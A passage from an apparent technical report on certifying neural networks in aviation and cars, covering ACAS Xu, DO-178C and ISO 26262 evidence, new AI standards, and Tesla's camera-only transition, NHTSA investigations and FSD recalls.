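Boniol and colleagues turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of code, too much to review by hand, then compared the code's output with every entry in the tables and found that all of them matched. This restores the exhaustive check that the networks had made impossible. Properties also become simpler to prove, because a program can combine the diagram with a second one that describes the forbidden cases and check whether the two overlap. Using this method, they found that some of the Reluplex properties fail in the tables.

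The diagrams are also fast, taking 7 millionths of a second on average on a small embedded computer, the BeagleBone Green, compared with 514 millionths for the networks. The slowest answer took almost 6 thousandths of a second, well within the one second between advisories.

For a single intruder, the networks no longer have a clear advantage. They were meant to solve a memory problem, and a conventional method now solves it without changing the table's advice.

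When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu calculates a set of scores for each one and combines them before choosing an advisory. The diagrams have no scores to combine. The safety nets for HCAS and VCAS have the same gap, because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to output only the best advisory. The system that Julian and colleagues describe also uses the scores to allow for sensor noise, by averaging them over several possible positions of the intruder. A team that adopted either repair would have to find another way to handle noise and show that it works. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger, and they leave the problem open.

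## Software standards for aircraft and cars applied to a neural network

A manufacturer that wanted to install the ACAS Xu networks in an aircraft would need good simulation results, and would also have to show a regulator that it had developed the software to a recognised standard. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. The equivalent for cars is ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and now in its second edition, from 2018. The committees that wrote these standards had hand-written code in mind, and some of the evidence they require reveals very little about a neural network.

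The aircraft standard, DO-178C, and the car standard, ISO 26262, both require more work where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C has levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Neither standard sets a target failure rate for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software. Software fails because people make mistakes while developing it, not because it wears out like a pump, so the guidance concentrates on rigorous ways of finding and correcting those mistakes.

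### Requirements, reviews and robustness tests

Under DO-178C, developers break each system requirement into high-level requirements for the software and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They keep links in both directions between these levels and the source code. For hand-written code, following the links from requirements to code shows that the code implements every requirement. Following them from code to requirements shows that every piece of code serves a requirement, so the program does only what the requirements call for.

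In a neural network, the links from requirements to code stop at the code that multiplies and adds. Engineers can trace a requirement such as "detect a No Entry sign" only to the parameters as a whole. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies jointly writing a new aviation standard, likewise notes that a machine develops the low-level design and that engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs.

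Developers can trace where a model came from. EASA's guidance for early applicants calls for records that run from the raw data through the training runs to the installed model (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). These records help engineers find the cause of a fault, and they show that the model in the aircraft is the one the team tested, but not that it meets a requirement.

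Code review is still worth doing, since a mistake in the multiplication loop would corrupt every answer. But the same few dozen lines of code can run all 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has about 13,300 parameters. A reviewer who has approved those lines knows that the program calculates networks correctly, but still doesn't know what any of them will advise.

Nobody can test every input, so DO-178C has engineers divide the inputs into equivalence classes, ranges that the program should treat alike, and test typical values and boundaries. Robustness tests extend this to abnormal inputs, such as a negative distance from the emergency brake's radar. One test can represent a whole class if the code treats every value in it the same way, which a reviewer can check by reading the comparisons in the code.

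A network offers no such assurance, because two nearly identical images can get different answers. The abnormal inputs that matter most are also hard to recognise as abnormal. A picture of a foggy road has the same size and number format as a picture of a sunny one, so a range check will accept both. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance adds objectives for this problem. Applicants have to test the model on independent data under small disturbances and adverse conditions, and give a quantified bound on how well it generalises to inputs it has not seen. For small networks, proofs like those Reluplex produces can provide stronger assurance.

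### Structural coverage: nine tests or one

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that no test reached. Unreached code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At level C, DO-178C requires tests to reach every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D.

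MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A hypothetical program might let an aircraft's thrust reversers open only if eight conditions all hold, including weight on the left wheels and weight on the right wheels. The conditions have 2⁸, or 256, combinations of true and false, but MC/DC needs only nine tests. In one test, all eight conditions are true and the reversers open. In each of the other eight, a different condition is false and the reversers stay shut. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests.

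These nine tests are quite good at finding mistakes. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" before the last condition, the reversers would open in the test with no weight on the left wheels. If the programmer had left out the condition for the right wheels, the reversers would open in the test with no weight on the right wheels. If the engineers had forgotten that test, the coverage report would show the gap.

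A network can make the same decision from the same eight inputs. Its program loops through the units, multiplying inputs by weights, adding up the results and applying max(0, x) to each sum, then makes a comparison at the end. The loops run in full on every input. The only decision inside them is whether a sum is positive. This decision has one condition, so coverage requires only that the tests produce both outcomes. In a network with hundreds of units, some sums will normally be positive and others negative, so a single input produces both. The comparison at the end may need a second test. If the processor calculates max(0, x) in one instruction, the loops contain no such decision, and one run covers them whatever the weights are. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise conclude that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

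If training produced a network that ignores the right wheels, the nine tests would still expose the fault, because engineers can derive them from the requirement without looking at the code. But a team that ran only two of them would also get a report of full coverage, and the report would not show that seven tests were missing. The team could run all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no inputs, but a camera image has too many possible values to test them all. In the extreme case of ACAS Xu, if one program runs all 45 networks, tests of a single network can give full coverage while the other 44 remain untested.

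A stricter measure could treat each unit as a separate decision and require tests that make its sum positive at least once and negative at least once. Researchers have proposed several such measures, called "neuron coverage". A few dozen tests might be enough for a network with 300 units, but they would cover only a few dozen of up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative sums. More importantly, no requirement defines what any particular unit is for, so an inactive unit does not indicate a missing test as an unreached branch does. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that testing based mainly on neural coverage, accuracy or input diversity gives limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

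Evidence about timing holds up better when a neural network replaces hand-written code. Developers have to establish the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take on the computer that will run it. In hand-written code, the time depends on which branches run, and the slowest route can be hard to find. A network of fixed size does the same number of multiplications for every input, so its timing is easier to bound, at least on a simple processor. The bound usually still holds after retraining if the size stays the same. However, some processors handle extremely small numbers more slowly, so new weights can change the timing even if the code stays the same.

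### Can new weights count as a data change?

If only the weights change, a developer might hope to keep the approval of the code and treat the weights as data. DO-178C has a category that seems to fit, the "parameter data item", which is a set of data that influences what the software does without changing the executable code, and that developers manage as a separate item. The usual examples are databases and configuration tables, but a weights file also matches this description.

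The category does not lower the standard of evidence, because the data has the same level, from A to E, as the software that uses it. What a developer can gain is permission to verify the data separately from the code, and DO-178C sets four conditions for that:

1. Tests show that the code correctly handles every data file with the right structure.
2. The code copes with files that have the wrong structure.
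3. Developers can verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of the file.
4. The project's records allow developers to manage the data separately.

A network can meet the first, second and fourth conditions fairly easily, but the third is difficult. If a table holds the length of each runway, an engineer can check every entry against a survey and knows how the software will use it. The 7,000th weight in a network has no correct value of its own to check against, and its effect depends on all the other weights. When the inputs are camera images, no one can verify all the resulting behaviour.

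So a weights file can take the form of a parameter data item, but in most cases the developer still has to verify it together with the code, and do so again for each new file. A network whose inputs come from a finite list, like those in the HCAS and VCAS safety nets, could be an exception, because a developer who ran each new weights file on the whole list would have a good case that the third condition holds.

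ISO 26262 has a similar category, calibration data, for values such as an engine's idle speed that engineers set after building the software. The standard's definition excludes executable or interpretable code. Whether a network's weights break this rule is debatable. They are only numbers, but they determine what the program does about as completely as a list of instructions would. Treating them as calibration data would follow the definition's wording but miss its purpose, which is to keep engineers from adding behaviour to the car through a file that nobody has reviewed as software.

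### Changes and operating history

Both standards require change-impact analysis. Under DO-178C, a developer who modifies approved software first considers the effect on the system safety assessment, then identifies the affected parts of the software and verifies them again. The recommended analyses cover data flow, control flow, timing and traceability. Retraining does not change the data flow, the control flow or, usually, the timing, and the traceability links do not extend to individual weights. All four analyses could therefore show little or no impact even when the retrained model behaves quite differently.

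Developers train a neural network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, which can alter its outputs slightly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires developers to show that the conversion does not degrade the model. If they later change the computer or the development tools, they need a new impact analysis, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

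Under ISO 26262, a change begins with a formal request. Engineers analyse its impact, decide whether to accept it, and redo the affected work, including the affected parts of the safety case. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, notes that no standard in any industry gives concrete techniques for finding those parts, and that safety engineers do it by hand. Its review of research published from 2000 to 2020 found 26 proposed methods, most of which tended to flag more of the safety case than a change had affected.

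ISO 26262 also lets a carmaker claim that a component is "proven in use" and rely on field data in place of some development evidence. The calculation is the same as for the emergency brake's 3/n rule, but with 70 per cent confidence instead of 95, so t hours without an incident support a rate below about 1.2/t per hour. ASIL D requires a rate below one incident per billion hours, so the component needs about 1.2 billion hours of use without an incident. That is a year's driving by three million cars at 400 hours each. ASIL A requires 12 million hours. The emergency brake's ten million kilometres, at an average of 50 km/h, come to only 200,000 hours.

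To keep its record of operating hours after a change, the carmaker has to show that the change does not affect the component's safety. An engineer may be able to show this for a small edit to hand-written code, but generally not for a retrained network, so the count starts again. A carmaker that released a retrained network every month would need 36 million cars to collect 1.2 billion hours before the next release. DO-178C has a comparable provision, product service history, with no fixed number of hours. Retraining causes the same problem there, because the history has to be relevant to the version the developer wants to install.

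### How much of ISO 26262 carried over in 2017

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, tried to measure the problem by reviewing the techniques in Part 6, the software part of the standard's first edition. They counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that carmakers would use machine learning only inside units and program the architecture conventionally, then sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups.

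Some of the 34 techniques apply to a neural network directly. These are mostly tests that treat the component as a closed box, such as trying boundary values, though engineers can also inject faults by breaking the network's connections or changing its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program together. About 40 per cent, or roughly 14, don't apply at all. For example, the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a set of weights.

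The count shows how many techniques carry over, but it is a weaker guide to how much protection they give. Losing the rule about variable names matters little if there are no variables to confuse. A technique can formally apply and still be uninformative, as when a team measures structural coverage of the multiplication loop. Salay and colleagues also found that the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong mostly to the lower ASILs, where the danger is smaller.

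They also observe that retraining on the same data can produce a different network, which makes it hard for engineers to reuse parts of an earlier assessment. They add that the standard assumes a complete specification against which engineers can check each stage of the work. A training set is always incomplete, and for a task such as recognising pedestrians, a complete specification may be impossible to write.

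Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard could require conventional programming for functions that people can fully specify. For other functions, they suggested it should allow learning, with partial specifications and safeguards such as a second recogniser trained on different data. The ACAS Xu networks would have been hard to justify under this rule, because the lookup table specified their task completely.

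### The replacements and their status

Standards bodies and regulators have since produced several documents about learned components. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as driverless cars and requires a safety case. EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to implement the European Union's AI Act. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management. The FAA's 2024 roadmap describes how the agency intends to approve AI.

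| Document | Status in early December 2026 | When a model is retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional form of ISO document | Repeat the affected development work and re-evaluate the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard; first edition 2020, third edition 2023 | Analyse the impact, then update the safety case |
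| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not yet law | Train offline, introduce the model through a controlled and documented change, monitor it in service |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Verify the new model and its integration again |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, not a rule | Seek approval for the new model |

For the last two documents, the entries about retraining are inferences from their restriction to models that stay fixed in use.

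EASA published its proposal on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The committee for the joint standard received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025. It then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

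EASA gives the clearest statement on retraining, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A certified system may not learn while in operation. Developers train it offline and introduce updates through "controlled and documented change processes", and operators monitor it for declining performance. This rules out a model that changes without anyone's knowledge, but it leaves open how much of the old evidence a developer may keep. UL 4600 is stricter about when to review the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues explain that any change to the design or the intended operating environment triggers a review. However, UL 4600 also lacks a method for deciding how much of the old evidence a developer may keep.

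The aviation documents also do not yet cover learned components at levels A and B, the two strictest. EASA's guidance excludes them, and the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will go no higher than level C. MC/DC is a level A requirement, so no aircraft manufacturer currently has to explain what it means for a neural network.

The first American approvals start at an even lower assurance level. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, replaced a computationally intensive algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a compact neural network, a swap much like the one in ACAS Xu. Collins and the FAA used an "issue paper", a document that settles a novel question for one project, to agree on how to show compliance. Collins supplied descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data, along with test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say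 this shows existing processes can certify a neural network. The project shows this only for level D, where DO-178C requires neither code review nor structural coverage, so Collins did not have to replace these two kinds of evidence, which are the least informative about a network.

### Extending the standards or changing the evidence

Engineers disagree about whether the old standards need additions or a different basis. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has chosen additions. Its draft inserts a stage between system design and software development, in which developers manage data, train a model and verify it. DO-178C then applies unchanged to the software that runs the model. The two organizations argue that a deployed model is software like any other, and is qualified if and only if it is correct. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) similarly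 adapts each requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the standard for cars, to supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples. It also adds requirements where there are gaps.

There is a good argument for adapting the existing standards to neural networks rather than writing separate ones. Most of an aircraft or car remains conventional, and separate rules for one component would create new gaps where the two sets of rules meet. Many old requirements also have a purpose that still applies even where their wording doesn't. Salay and colleagues suggest stating the purpose, so that a rule about variable names becomes a requirement to use accepted methods of making a component understandable.

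Rigorous development supports a claim about hand-written code because people who follow the process rules find most of their mistakes, and the remaining behaviour is what they intended. The case for requiring different evidence for neural networks is that a team can follow every rule for handling data and training a network and still get one that fails on 2 per cent of images. SAE International's 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which preceded the joint standard, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related objection that the joint draft concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity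 to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

Pai expects regulators to require numerical safety targets for learned components as well as the usual levels of rigour. A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are not random. What varies is which inputs occur. Pai defines the probability of failure as

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x),

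where the sum runs over all inputs x, 1(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Retraining alters 1(x). Taking the aircraft to a different airport alters Pr(x), so the failure rate can rise although the model is unchanged.

Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight, and the component examines 12 images before it has to decide. Suppose it reports a sign if the network detects one in at least 6 of the 12. If the network misses the sign in 12 per cent of images, independently, the component fails in about 1.6 of every 10,000 encounters and meets the target. But the images show the same sign through the same camera within seconds of each other, so if glare hides the sign in one, it probably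 hides it in the next. In the worst case the 12 images are no better than one, and the failure rate is 12 per cent, more than 700 times higher. Whether the component meets a numerical target therefore depends on assumptions such as independence, and engineers need conventional safety analysis to find them.

The two approaches differ most in what evidence a developer can keep after retraining. If the approach relies on evidence about the process, reviews of the labelling rules, training program and test tools remain valid as long as the team reuses the same rules, program and tools. If it relies on evidence about the finished model, the team has to measure everything again, although it can automate most of that work. But if the team tests twenty versions on the same images and releases the one with the best score, that score will tend to overstate how well the model performs on the road or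 in the air, because the test was used to choose it. The team therefore has to keep collecting test data that played no part in choosing the model.

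## Tesla's replacement of radar with cameras, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, Tesla began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar. They rely on cameras and neural networks, a combination Tesla calls Tesla Vision. This went further than the hypothetical emergency brake example, in which the team replaced a rule but kept the radar that fed it. The change affected safety features such as emergency braking, as well as Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. Tesla has not published its safety argument for the change, so what outsiders know comes mostly from ratings, complaints and two federal investigations.

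### Measured distance and inferred distance

A car radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from an object at a distance of ct/2. For a car 60 metres ahead, t is 0.4 millionths of a second. Relative motion shifts the echo's frequency, so the radar can also measure how fast the gap is closing. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, a closing speed of 10 metres per second shifts the echo by about 5,100 hertz. The radar can measure both distance and closing speed without recognising the object. The waves are about 4 millimetres long and lose little strength in fog or dust, and sunlight does not overwhelm the receiver.

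A camera image contains no distances, so a network has to infer them from cues such as size. A car 1.8 metres wide and 60 metres away takes up about 1.7 degrees of the view, but a network that overestimated the car's width as 2 metres would place it 67 metres away. Speed is harder to infer because the image changes so little between frames. If the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the image of the car grows by less than 2 per cent in a tenth of a second. Networks can become quite accurate by combining many such cues over many frames, but every cue depends on light from the car reaching the camera clearly. If low sun washes out the car ahead, the network loses its evidence for the car's existence, distance and speed at once.

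Radar also has weaknesses, because it locates objects only coarsely in height and direction, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. Gilboy (2021) reported in *NHTSA Downgrades Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Ratings After Tesla Removes Radar* that Tesla owners were already complaining of cars that braked for overpasses. While the cars still had radar, Autopilot also had trouble with fixed objects and with lorries crossing its path. Krisher (2021) reported in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* that at least three people had died in crashes into trailers or a highway barrier by the time Tesla removed radar.

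### The ratings episode of 2021

Tesla briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on the change. NHTSA then removed its check marks for four recommended features from cars built on or after 27 April 2021. Claims Journal lists the features as forward collision warning, lane departure warning, crash imminent braking (which applies the brakes automatically) and dynamic brake support (which adds force when the driver brakes too gently). The magazine Consumer Reports dropped the Model 3 from its Top Picks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, withdrew its Top Safety Pick+ award from the cars without radar.

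NHTSA told Consumer Reports that its listings depended on whether it had verified the technology, so a car could still have a feature that lacked a check mark. Tesla's website, which Teslarati quotes, described the features as available on delivery and only awaiting "confirmatory testing".

NHTSA and the IIHS in effect carried out a simple and effective change-impact analysis. No test had failed, but the old results came from cars with radar, so both organizations stopped applying them to cars without it. NHTSA divided the 2021 models into an "Earlier Release" and a "Later Release", which kept the old results with the old cars, much as Jaradat and Graydon's manifests would. Tesla meanwhile narrowed the conditions of use. According to Gilboy, it temporarily capped Autosteer, the lane-keeping function, at 75 mph and made the cars keep a longer distance from traffic ahead.

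The IIHS retested the Model 3 within weeks and restored its award in June. The camera-only Model Y regained its own in December. The results in IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* make a direct comparison possible:

| Test | Built before May 2021, with radar | Built after April 2021, cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided both collisions | Avoided both collisions |
| Child crossing, 12 mph | Slowed by 3 mph before impact | Avoided |
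| Child crossing, 25 mph | Slowed by 5 mph before impact | Avoided |
| Adult crossing, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided both collisions | Avoided both collisions |
| Adult walking along the road, 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult walking along the road, 37 mph | Slowed by 34 mph before impact | Avoided |

These are good results for the cameras, but they don't show that removing the radar caused the improvement. The older rating covers cars from as far back as 2017, and newer software may account for some of the difference. An IIHS testing manager said more cautiously in the summer of 2021 that performance "seems to be similar for both systems", according to SlashGear's *Tesla Model 3 Re-Awarded Safety Ratings After Tesla Vision Testing*. Even so, Tesla's *Model Y Awarded IIHS Top Safety Pick+* (2021) fairly states that both models received the highest possible crash-avoidance scores after the change.

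The pedestrian tests took place by day, and the IIHS lists no test in glare, fog or dust. All of its tests check whether the car brakes when needed, and none checks for unnecessary braking, the first problem to attract the regulator's attention.

### Braking for no reason

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22-002, into Teslas that braked suddenly on the highway with nothing in front of them. The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints in nine months. NHTSA had received 758 by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla for information (NHTSA, 2022).

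The investigation ended more than four years later, on 29 June 2026. By then the agency had received 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, or about one for every 27. In a typical report, a car using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Investigators found no collisions.

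According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Cars with radar had braked for overpasses, so the problem did not begin with the change. Complaints also rose after a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so they are a poor measure of how often cars braked. Braking for shadows does suggest that removing radar may have contributed, because a shadow can look like an object to a camera but returns no radar echo.

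Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and it required no action from Tesla. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The second investigation, PE24031, concerns the opposite failure. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in which FSD was engaged and visibility was poor. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. The investigation grew from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million.

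NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that when Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021, it also developed a "degradation detection system", software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla sent it to existing cars as well as new ones. The investigation covers cars from model year 2016 onwards, many of which left the factory with radar, yet NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras. A car's build date therefore doesn't show which sensors FSD uses, although it was enough to distinguish cars for the ratings in 2021.

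NHTSA counts nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it, and it was concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

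The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The same limits weaken any argument from operating history, because the 3/n rule for failure-free kilometres works only if someone would have noticed and recorded a failure.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for any validation in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions. It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked about updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they led the system to miss more real hazards.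 This question about updates connects the two investigations. If a network gives each scene a score and the car brakes when the score exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold prevents some phantom braking but makes the car ignore some real obstacles. NHTSA has not said that Tesla's updates had this effect.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but the document's contents are not public and its title is weak evidence.

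Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2021 that vision is so much more precise than radar that it was "better to double down on vision than do sensor fusion", as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status* (2021) reports. Sensor fusion combines the readings of different sensors. In private messages later published by Electrek, Musk wrote that radar had come to lower the signal-to-noise ratio, and that pure vision was therefore safer than vision with radar. He conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better, but said no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this, and mentions reports that Tesla engineers had warned him against removing radar. Cost may also have played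 a part, since Gilboy cites an industry report that linked the decision to the 2021 chip shortage.

The technical argument for removing radar is worth taking seriously, because a second sensor helps only if the software can tell when to trust it. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, designers can either accept needless braking or let the camera overrule the radar. The emergency brake team had the same choice with its old rule and its classifier.

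Tesla said in April 2025 that it had a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. It has also asked Tesla whether 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", imply more capability than the system has.

### Independence and common causes of failure

Suppose a car has two ways of detecting a hazard, each of which misses 1 hazard in 1,000, and brakes if either detects one. The chance that both miss is

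Pr(A and B miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A has missed).

If channels A and B each miss 1 hazard in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same hazard 1 time in 1,000,000. If B misses half of the hazards that A misses, both miss 1 in 2,000. A claim of one in a million therefore needs evidence about how the failures are related, as well as how often each channel fails.

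Weather and light can make failures more likely to occur together. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of hazards occur in poor visibility. The camera system misses a far larger share of these than of other hazards, while the radar works equally well in good and poor visibility. Within each condition, the failures are independent.

| | Clear conditions | Poor visibility | All hazards |
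|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Camera system misses | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Radar misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Camera system and radar both miss | 1 in 10 million | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two separate camera systems both miss | 1 in 100 million | 81 in 10,000 | about 1 in 12,000 |

Each channel fails equally often overall, but a second camera system is a much worse backup for the first than radar is, because glare makes both camera systems fail. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The example probably understates how often the two camera systems fail together, since networks that share the same lenses and training data would also tend to fail on the same images within each condition.

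The example also shows how a car could pass its retests while a safety argument about poor visibility remained unresolved. In a hundred test runs in clear conditions, the camera system alone has a 99 per cent chance of missing nothing, so the tester would very likely see a perfect score with or without the radar. Twenty runs in poor visibility would have about an 85 per cent chance of exposing at least one miss. The IIHS checked emergency braking feature by feature, and its verdict can be correct for the conditions it tested, but no check mark covers independence, which is a property of the car as a whole.

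How much protection the radar provided depends on how Tesla's earlier software combined the two sensors, which is not public. If it braked only when both agreed, the radar reduced false alarms but raised the chance of missing a hazard to about 2 in 1,000 with these figures. Tesla has also changed much else since 2021. It later replaced its hand-written driving code with a neural network, and it changed the behaviour that NHTSA is investigating separately under PE25012, which concerns traffic violations with FSD engaged.

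The degradation detection system supports a different safety argument, that the driver takes over when the cameras cannot see. This makes the driver the second channel, but fog and low sun also impair human eyes. The detector may be impaired too. NHTSA asks about the training data and error counts of two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that both are learned modules working from the same camera images. Even a correct warning helps only if the driver has time to react. As with Boeing's 4-second figure for MCAS, the assumed reaction time needs evidence, in this case from ordinary drivers who are not expecting a failure.

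The claim that removing radar left a gap in the argument about poor visibility is an inference from these documents. NHTSA has not ruled that FSD has a defect or said that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. A comparison of the old and new systems in glare, fog and dust would be the most direct evidence either way, but Tesla has not published one.

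## Tesla's replacement of hand-written driving code with a neural network

In January 2024 Tesla began sending customers a version of FSD that uses one neural network, instead of more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, to decide what the car does. Tesla had already recalled FSD twice for breaking traffic rules, and both times it had promised to keep the fix in later releases.

### Two recalls in hand-written code

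The first recall concerned a function called "rolling stop", which Tesla introduced in October 2020 in FSD Beta, its name for the system at the time. The function let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) gives the seven conditions that all had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
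2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Some conditions depended on networks that recognise cars and people, but the rule combining them was explicit. MC/DC, the coverage measure from the aircraft and car standards, suits such a rule well. Eight tests would be enough to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

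Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars. It knew of no crashes. Firmware release 2021.44.30.15 was the first to disable the function, and Tesla wrote that later releases would keep it disabled.

NHTSA requested the second, larger recall on 25 January 2023, telling Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company did not agree with the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to recall 362,758 cars. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

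Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes what the update changed:

- **Yellow lights.** Some cars had driven through intersections late in the yellow phase. The new logic weighed the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the intersection, and how far across the car would be when the light turned red.
- **Stop signs.** NHTSA's concern was how long the car appeared to stand still, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection. Tesla changed how the car slowed on the way to the sign, so that the manoeuvre would feel "more perceptible and natural".
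- **Speed limits.** The car began adjusting earlier to the speed limit signs it detected. Tesla also removed a setting that let drivers exceed the limit by a fixed number of miles per hour, and kept only the percentage setting.
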